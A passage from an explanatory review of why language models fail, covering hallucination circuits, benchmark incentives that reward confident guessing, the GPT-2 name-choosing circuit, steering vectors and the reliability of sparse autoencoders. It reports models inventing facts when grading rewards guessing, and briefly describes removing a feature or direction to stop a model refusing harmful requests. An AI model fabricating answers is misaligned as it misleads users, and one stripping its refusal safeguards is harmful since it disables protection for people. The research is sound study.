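If that MLP were the whole cause, disabling it should restore the right answer. Venkatesh set the MLP's output to zero in the smaller Llama model and replaced it in the larger one with its average output on lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | Llama-3.2-1B, normal | Llama-3.2-1B, MLP disabled | Llama-3.2-3B, MLP output averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
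| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

In the smaller model, disabling the MLP corrected no errors and made the one right answer wrong. In the larger model, the answers were at least close to correct. Other components may be producing the same error or taking over when the MLP is disabled. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes both as common obstacles in this kind of research.

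The probes may simply have read the length of the prompt instead of a count, because every extra apple makes the prompt one token longer. That would fit another of Venkatesh's results, in which one of the successful Qwen models still answered 10 when a banana replaced one of the ten apples in the middle of the list. But the same model answered 0 when all ten items were bananas, so it cannot be using length alone.

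Commas between the words had already fixed the answer in Llama-3.2-3B, so Venkatesh predicted that anything else that broke up the run of repeated words would too. New lines and vertical bars both worked. No separator helped in the other two failing models, though an earlier result in the same paper conflicts with this, because commas did help the Qwen model. The prediction was useful for one model, and Venkatesh could have made it from the comma result alone.

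### Inventing a paper

Invented facts are a more serious problem than counting errors, and tracing has produced a more general explanation of them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of such a person. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Training a model only to continue text encourages it to guess, which is the starting point for a statistical explanation of invented facts. Later training teaches it to decline to guess in conversations with users.

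The researchers found features that make the model more likely to decline to answer, and these seem to be active by default in any conversation. A question about Michael Jordan activates features that respond to familiar names and known answers. These suppress the features for declining, so the model answers "Basketball". Interventions supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

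The model can then invent an answer when its features for familiar names and known answers activate by mistake. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. The features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised Karpathy's name, even though it did not know the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. It had also declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

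Lindsey and colleagues worked out the mechanism on questions about sport and then found it behind a mistake about academic papers, so the explanation did more than redescribe a known error. It also predicts that a model will fabricate most about people whose names are familiar to the model but about whom it has learned little else. They give one natural example of this and no error rates, but researchers could test the prediction on many names using only the model's answers.

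The repair is less promising, because suppressing the "known answer" features also made the model less certain of facts it had learned about Jordan. Doing this for every question would probably lose some right answers. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

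Newer models still get facts wrong, as GPT-5 did on some of Calderon and colleagues' questions, but the scores do not show whether a false sense of familiarity caused these errors. A developer who suspected this cause in a new model would have to look for the mechanism again, but would know to start with names that are only moderately famous.

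## Can a failure be explained without opening the model?

Researchers may have to search for a mechanism again in each new model, but many models share a training objective and much of their training data. Some researchers therefore try to explain failures from training alone, by working out where a model's training task and data should lead it to go wrong. One example is the explanation of the reversal curse based on next-word prediction.

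### Probable answers and improbable ones

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied this approach to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compare it to predicting an animal's abilities from the problems it has to solve. Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds and finds them months later, and it has a better spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on stored seeds. A biologist could predict this difference without examining either bird's brain.

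Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. The researchers therefore predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in such text, and better when the right answer is probable text. The second prediction is surprising for tasks with only one right answer, such as decoding a shift cipher, where each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy".

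The prediction follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how probable the answer is as ordinary text. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second wouldn't matter. But suppose a model that has learned it imperfectly has to decode "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" If "owl" fits the code 20 times better than "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more probable in that sentence, the model will favour "own" by 50 to 1. These numbers are made up, but GPT-4 did answer "own". On a set of sentences altered in this way, both models wrote the expected word more often than the right one. The explanation predicted which mistake the models would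 make, so this result is good evidence for it.

GPT-4's accuracy on other comparisons mostly fitted the predictions too:

| Task | Common task or probable answer | Rare task or improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Decode a shift of 13 | News sentence: 51% | Jumbled words: 13% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
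| Apply a formula | Celsius to Fahrenheit: 33% | A similar formula with no special use: 0% |

Difficulty does not explain the cipher results, since GPT-4 also scored 76% with a shift of 3. Sorting numbers served as a control because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, whereas it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%).

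One result did not fit the theory proposed by McCoy and colleagues. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in the web text that the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents, which outsiders cannot check. The theory also predicts only which of two cases will be harder, not by how much.

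### A change in training

OpenAI had also trained o1 to reason before answering, so testing it could show whether the predictions held after a change in training. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave an early version of o1 some of the same tasks. On the cipher with a shift of 13, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. GPT-4's percentages were already out of date, but o1, like GPT-4, was more accurate when the answer was more probable.

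The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter. The length of o1's hidden reasoning also provided some evidence of a gap. The model formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task. On three of the five pairs of tasks, though, it used about the same number of tokens for both versions.

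As models improve, this theory becomes harder to test. If a model scores nearly 100% on both versions of a task, the effect may have disappeared, or the task may be too easy to show it. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others for language models, not that models cannot do them. That claim is likely to last longer than a claim of inability, but it is less useful to someone who needs to know how often a new model will fail.

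### Why pretrained models invent facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' confident factual errors to how they are trained. It gives one explanation based on pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and another based on the later training that makes it a useful assistant.

The first explanation compares writing true statements with judging whether a statement is true. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. If the model judges badly, it must also write falsehoods:

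$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is its error rate when judging an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. $V$ and $E$ are the sets of true and false statements. For birthdays the second term is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, here a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data at the threshold. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if it were large, rescaling the probabilities would reduce the model's training error.

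A model cannot infer a birthday that was missing from its training data, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face such birthdays using an idea from Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a count belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

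The exact bound is lower when there is little data. For $N$ training examples, of which a share $s$ contain a birthday that appears only once, it is

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

with at least 99% probability. With $s = 0.2$ and perfect calibration, this guarantees an error rate of about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

The proof does not rely on transformers or next-word prediction, so changing the architecture would not avoid the problem. But it does assume that the model is calibrated. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, and later training can make a model less calibrated, as happened with GPT-4. The bound therefore does not show that finished chatbots must invent facts.

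The definition of a fact matters too. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines truth only by the training documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it makes a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 version defines errors separately from the training documents and includes questions from users, but assumes the training data contain no false statements. Real data do contain them, which would probably add to the errors.

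The theory explains less about letter-counting errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to a "poor model", meaning one that cannot represent the rule or has not learned it well. That is probably right, but someone has to study the model or its answers to find out which rules it handles badly.

### When guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, right-or-wrong grading gives a guess $p$ points on average and "I don't know" zero. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

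They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. "I don't know" still scores zero.

| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t=0$) | Penalty of 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty of 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty of 9 ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
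| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions. One declines the other 30, while the other guesses and gets six right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the guesser leads 76 to 70. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser scores 76 − 24 = 52 and falls behind. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding a few tests for invented facts will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

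The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows how to maximise a score. Kalai and colleagues did not train copies of a model under both grading schemes to see whether the penalty reduced invented facts. Their explanation also doesn't predict which questions a model will decline, whereas the circuit for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives some indication.

### Memorised but not available

Explanations that appeal to a model's training are hard to test when nobody outside the company can count how often a fact appears in the training data. Researchers can get around this by training small models on artificial text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) did this in *Physics of Language Models*, part of a series in which they look for general laws of language models rather than facts about one version.

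They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested whether it could answer the same kinds of question about the other half. Its training data included those people's biographies but no questions about them.

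| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five with different wording, in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in random order | 96.6% |

When trained on one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time when reading a biography, but usually could not give the same fact when asked for it. Using a larger model and showing it each biography 1,350 times did not help. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, were a partial exception, with 33% accuracy.

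This suggested that the model had linked each fact to the text before it instead of to the person. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with probes. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, a probe could identify the employer almost perfectly right after the name.

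The researchers did open the model, but their causal evidence came from changing the training data. The probes helped explain why the change worked. Including questions about half of the people from the start of training also helped, raising accuracy on questions about the other half to 86.6%, even with one biography each. Giving some people several biographies improved the answers about people who had only one.

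In these experiments, varied wording and order mattered much more for recall than repetition did. So when a model fails to answer a question, adding more copies of the source document may not fix the failure.

### Do the small experiments predict large ones?

Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results in a follow-up with 20 million people and models with a billion weights. There is also indirect evidence from real text. Nvidia trained models with 8 billion weights on different collections of web text. The best model, trained on a collection that combined filtering with rewriting by a language model, averaged 60.1 on ten benchmarks, compared with 57.0 and 53.2 for models trained on two collections without rewriting. The rewriting may have helped, but the collections also differed in other ways.

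In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) ran a more direct test. He had already compared model designs on artificial tasks, using models with fewer than 100 million weights. To check seven findings from these small models, he trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one to two trillion tokens of real text. Six findings held, although the evidence for one of them comes from runs he did not report in detail. The seventh could not be tested.

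One successful prediction concerned a failure that benchmarks had missed. Linear models replace attention with a running memory of fixed size, so they need less computation to process long inputs. The small experiments suggested that these models would be poor at retrieving information from their input. Allen-Zhu tested this by stating five people's birth years, mixing in unrelated text, and asking for the first person's birth year. The table compares two of his models, each with 8 billion weights.

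| Model | Average on 13 standard benchmarks | Birth years retrieved with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 67.9% | 68.2% |
| Transformer | 67.1% | 98.2% |

The linear model had enough memory for five names and years, so Allen-Zhu thinks it had not learned what to keep. He does not rule out that much longer training or better data would fix this.

The finding that linear models learn to combine facts more slowly than transformers could not be tested on real text, because hardly any model learned to do it at all. The models were told Ann's birth year and that Bob was born in the same year, and had to give Bob's birth year without writing out any reasoning. With three years to choose from, guessing would score 33%. Only the largest transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

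Allen-Zhu argues that in such cases the large experiment cannot measure the skill. Another of his predictions, that extra links between neighbouring tokens would improve transformers, gives this some support. An earlier test with 100 billion tokens showed no clear benefit, but with at least ten times as much text, and better text, the models with the links did better in every matched comparison. But if a null result always means that the experiment was too small, no large experiment can count against the small ones, so the predictions need a stated scale at which they should hold.

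The same researcher also made and tested these predictions, and a model with 8 billion weights is far smaller than the leading models. Still, the results show that at least some findings from artificial text carry over to real text in models about 80 times larger.

### Towards a theory of training

A more ambitious programme aims to derive such regularities mathematically. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of the training process, which they call "learning mechanics", is beginning to emerge. They cite five kinds of evidence:

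- simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly;
- limits that make the mathematics easier, such as infinitely wide networks;
- simple laws that describe overall quantities, such as how error falls as models grow;
- theories of training settings, such as the learning rate;
- patterns that recur across different designs and datasets.

The work on training settings already has a practical use. The best learning rate normally changes with a network's width, so finding it for a large model takes a lot of compute. Researchers can keep the best rate nearly constant by scaling a network's settings in a particular way, which lets them find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. But the proof is for infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary sizes.

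Simon and colleagues answer the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that researchers now have far more phenomena to study and can test ideas quickly. They accept that a theory of large language models will take considerable time, but expect theories of smaller parts to be useful before then. They also agree that researchers need a theory of the data as well as the network.

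The main limitation of learning mechanics for studying failures is that it mostly predicts averages over a whole model. A law that predicts overall error does not predict whether a model will misread "owl" or invent a birthday. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

### Rivals or partners?

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. They relate these to the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the physical implementation of a computation, the steps it follows, and what it computes. McCoy and colleagues also use Marr's levels, but place their own work at the level of what the model computes. They claim only that GPT-4's behaviour should look as if it calculated the two factors in Bayes'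 rule, not that it does calculate them. Explanations from training can therefore differ greatly, and most do not specify the steps a model follows.

The training and mechanistic explanations of invented facts are compatible. If penalising wrong answers in training made a model guess less, it would do so by changing something inside the model, perhaps the circuit that responds to familiar names. A developer could use the training explanation to decide what to change in the next model, and could use the circuit to alter the current one.

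The two approaches do compete when someone claims that the training data and objective are enough to predict a failure. The 100 copies of BERT are a strong counterexample, because they shared both but learned different shortcuts. The data explained why a shortcut was likely, but finding out which one a particular copy had learned required testing that copy or examining its weights.

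## Do mechanistic explanations hold up and carry over to new models?

Analysing one model takes a lot of work, so researchers want the explanation to hold for other prompts and other models. A second analysis of the same model should also reach the same explanation. One circuit in GPT-2 is a good test case because researchers have studied it repeatedly since 2022.

### How GPT-2 chooses a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the model gave it a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. They started at the model's final output and worked backwards. At each stage, they replaced one attention head's output with its output for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured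 how much less the model favoured the right name.

The circuit they found uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Its main steps are:

1. At the word after the first "John", *previous-token heads* record that the word before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* find the first "John" and *induction heads* find the word after it. Both pass on the position of the repeated name.
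3. At the final word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for "subject") pick up this position and turn the next heads' attention away from "John".
4. *Name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit also has heads called negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit confident mistakes. Other heads, called backup name movers, take over the copying if the ordinary name movers stop working. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the ordinary name movers, the gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5%. They suspect the backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

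With every attention head outside the circuit replaced by its average activation, the gap between the two scores was still 87% of its normal size, which was 3.56. But a circuit can pass this test and still leave out parts that the model uses. The researchers therefore removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compared what remained:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

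$F$ is the average gap between the two scores. If the circuit is complete, this difference should be small no matter which heads are removed. It was small when the heads were chosen at random or by type, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads where it reached 3.09, almost as large as the original gap. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

### New inputs

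Since the circuit avoids the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two mentions of John. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of these passages, up from 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

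Here, a mechanism correctly predicted a failure on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the mechanism. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort. The prediction was also only roughly right. A model that simply discarded every repeated name would have none left and would have to guess, so it should be wrong about half the time.

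*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two later studies of the same task. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the original circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that these circuits fall into families. The original circuit may therefore be partly an average over several ways of doing the task. Newell saw the same problem in averaging over people who use different methods.

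Some mechanistic claims are much simpler than a circuit. One is that a trait, such as a tendency to flatter users, corresponds to a single direction in a model's activations. Adding that direction should then strengthen the trait whatever the input. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the trait. For each question $x$, they recorded the model's activation $a$ at the answer with the trait, $y_+$, and at the other answer, $y_-$. The average difference is the "steering vector":

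$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)\in D}\bigl[a(x,y_+) - a(x,y_-)\bigr]$$

They then added multiples of the vector $v$ to the activations of two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, while the models answered other questions from the same dataset. The effect varied widely from question to question, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. Part of the variation came from the answer labels. In some datasets steering worked better when the answer with the trait was option A, and in others when it was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the options when they made the vector.

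Changing the prompt was less damaging. When Tan and colleagues added instructions to show more or less of a trait, the traits that had been easiest to steer mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. There was a weak tendency for vectors to work less well under a new prompt that had already changed the model's behaviour a lot. This tendency is awkward for developers, who often want steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

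Researchers can partly predict when steering will be unreliable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 of these datasets in Llama and found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, and when the vector clearly separated the two kinds of answer. A developer can check both before using a vector.

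The text that researchers use for an analysis also affects what they find. Lee and colleagues cite the refusal feature that failed on web text, but the original experiment showed something slightly different. The experimenters trained two sparse autoencoders on a Qwen chat model's activations, one using web text and the other using chat conversations. They then tested whether the autoencoders would find a known direction that controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. A single feature from the chat autoencoder matched the direction about as well as 32 features from the web-text one. Removing that feature from the model's activations also worked better for stopping refusals. Harmful requests are rare in web text, so the web-text autoencoder probably had too few examples to learn a separate feature for them. The experiment used only one small model and one autoencoder for each kind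 of text.

### Analysing the same model twice

Sparse autoencoders can also give different results when nothing about the model or the text has changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two training runs that differed only in the random numbers that set the autoencoder's initial weights. They paired each feature from one run with a feature from the other, and counted the pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. By this measure, 42% of features were shared for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, whose autoencoder had about 131,000 features.

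Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A second analysis may therefore miss a feature even when its meaning is clear.

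Very small autoencoders are much more stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), one with only 15 features had an average match of 93.3% across five training runs. More training data also helps, but reconstruction quality, the usual measure, doesn't show how much is needed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs on Gemma-2-2B with one on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations only slightly worse, but only 2% of its features closely matched those from the large run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

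Unstable features may matter less than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, though most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. This average is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the autoencoders were smaller and the matching rule was looser. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often.

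The unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region of the model's activation space, even though they differed individually. For example, a direction midway between three perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, with each of them. It would count as unmatched, although a combination of the three describes it exactly. Researchers who use the whole region can tolerate such mismatches, but they are a problem for anyone who names a single feature as the cause of a failure.

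Some of the apparent stability of autoencoder features comes from reusing the same starting point in training. Paulo and Belrose learned that the Gemma Scope autoencoders were all trained with the same random seed, which probably helps explain why earlier work could match their features between layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a training method that improves agreement between autoencoders trained with different seeds, and attributes the gains of a previous method, archetypal autoencoders, to shared initial weights.

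Circuits have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms, searched for units that behaved like the algorithms' steps, and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

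The number of explanations rose steeply as the researchers made the networks larger, but fell when they trained a network to compute up to four functions at once. A language model is much larger and computes many more functions, so it is hard to know how the result would scale. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. But those layers were about as small as the XOR network, so this adds little evidence about scale.

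XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in the experiment, and every perfect circuit gives the right output for all of them. The choice of explanation therefore makes no difference to predicting outputs. But the explanations differ on which units do what, and someone repairing the network would need to know that. Méloux and colleagues accept that having many explanations may not matter if each helps people predict or control the model. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

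Bayat Makou and colleagues found many circuits for one task in real language models, but concluded that the circuits did the same thing. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the answer is "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data. They used an automated search to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others, so the difference does not show that the models copy rare words in a special way. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

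Their tests could have detected a real difference, since they distinguished the rules in small models trained to use two separate ones. Repeated searches with equally common tokens also produced different circuits, so the search seems to pick one of many adequate sets of connections. A common way of scoring circuits hides this by keeping all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them, which raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

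*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to find a circuit can also change it substantially, even when the new examples mean the same thing. Yet *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that researchers seldom report how uncertain a circuit is. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest extracting a circuit several times and keeping only the connections that recur in most runs.

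Steering directions aren't unique either. Braun made vectors for the same trait from seven types of prompt, and the vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several distinct directions that all make a model refuse more often. They differ mainly in how the model refuses, for example by citing a policy or by asking for clarification.

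### New models

The evidence on whether mechanisms carry over to other models is mixed. As evidence that they do, Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Tigges and colleagues found consistent circuits for the Mary-and-John task across Pythia models of different sizes. They also cite work showing that "successor heads", which move from one item in a series to the next, such as from Monday to Tuesday, recur in several families of models.

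However, Wang and colleagues also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from the model they had studied. A small number of heads again directly affected the output, but some of them did not attend to the two names as the name movers do. Even training runs of the same model can differ in how many heads it takes to carry an answer, as He and colleagues found. Researchers can reasonably expect a new model to have heads that copy names, but they cannot assume that it will have the same number or that removing them will have the same effect.

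Tan and colleagues found that the traits that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77, or 0.59 when the prompts had changed. The two models differ in size, design and training data, so the researchers conclude that how well steering works depends mostly on the trait and the dataset. Someone with a third model could use this to guess which traits are worth trying to steer, although two models are a small sample.

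Further training can change what a feature responds to. Autoencoders trained on a base model, which has learned only to continue text, reconstruct the activations of its chat version about as well as those of the base model. But the features are active on different inputs, and some begin to respond to harmful instructions. So a label that researchers gave a feature before the further training may be wrong afterwards, even though the feature is still there.

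### Do the explanations help?

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In their tests, the autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports a similar result for detecting whether a question is answerable. Probes on Gemma 2's activations did better than autoencoder features on questions from the same domain, and the features worked inconsistently on new domains.

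These comparisons give probes an advantage, because a probe is trained on labelled examples of exactly what it has to detect, whereas an autoencoder is trained without any information about the task. An autoencoder might still reveal something that nobody had thought to label. But for a failure that developers have already identified, a probe takes fewer resources and, on this evidence, is more accurate.

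Developers who find a mechanism may still not know how to change it. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that knowing where a language model stores a fact does not help researchers choose where to edit the model to change that fact. Similarly, the name movers in GPT-2 have the largest direct effect on the right answer, yet disabling them barely changes the result because the backups take over.

### Three responses

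In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the search for mechanisms has had "roughly nonexistent" returns, and that funders should reduce their support and plan on the assumption that it will not succeed. They give several examples of findings that did not last. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but on another dataset it responded to a different one. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla used for one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

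Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could explain a leading model briefly enough for a person to grasp, because its weights fill terabytes and a paragraph is unlikely to capture its behaviour. A summary that short would also leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but a single failure can have a short explanation. Baeumel and colleagues' rule that a model looks one digit ahead fits in one sentence, and it correctly identified a group of easy-looking sums that models often get wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop and which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. Steering vectors are one of its tools, so Tan and colleagues' results count against relying on it too.

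In reply, Nanda and colleagues (2025) defend a pragmatic approach, in which researchers judge their work by its results on measurable tasks. By that standard, DeepMind's comparison was useful because it showed that a probe worked better for the task, and it matters less whether an explanation is unique. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard autoencoder features as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a list of what the model "truly" uses.

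The weakness of this approach is that the measurable task is usually a substitute for the real concern. Barez and colleagues call such work "proxy-task-oriented" and list how well the proxies match the real concern among the field's open problems. For example, a probe that detects harmful requests in a test set may miss them when users phrase them differently.

Gao (2025) argues for continuing to seek full understanding. Barez and colleagues call this the ambitious programme and survey ways to make the goal easier to reach, such as training models with mostly zero weights, which leaves fewer connections to explain. The case for completeness is strongest when developers need to rule out a failure, because a partial explanation may miss other ways the failure could occur. Wang and colleagues' test is a demanding target for the programme because it requires an explanation to still match the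 model after someone removes any combination of the parts it describes.

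## Must behaviour be described before mechanisms are sought?

Even a complete account of one model's internals may be useless for a successor with a different design. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) therefore want researchers to work out what models do, in much more detail than a benchmark score provides, before they look for mechanisms.

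### The Newformer

Holtzman and colleagues imagine that a company releases the "Newformer", a model that beats every transformer on the vast majority of benchmarks. It has no attention, and some of its parts do not allow the gradient calculations that many analysis tools rely on. Its training data are public, but nobody can afford to train another one. Smaller versions behave differently, so small training experiments like Allen-Zhu's would not work either.

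Tools tied to attention would fail on the Newformer, since it has no attention heads to patch or switch off. But researchers could still give it text and check whether its output repeats phrases more often than its training text does, how many worked examples it needs to pick up a task, and how well it handles spelling mistakes. They could also test it on the sentence pairs in HANS without changing them.

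A milder version of this has already happened. Before transformers, many language models were recurrent networks, which keep a running memory of the text. Researchers had developed methods for displaying the gates that control this memory, but these methods could not be used on transformers, which have no such gates.

Newer designs such as Mamba and RWKV use a running memory again. According to Barez and colleagues, many current techniques do not apply directly to them. Patching is also harder to interpret in mixture-of-experts models, which process each activation with only a few of their many sub-networks. Changing one activation can change which sub-networks the model uses later, so researchers cannot easily separate the effect of the activation from the effect of using different sub-networks.

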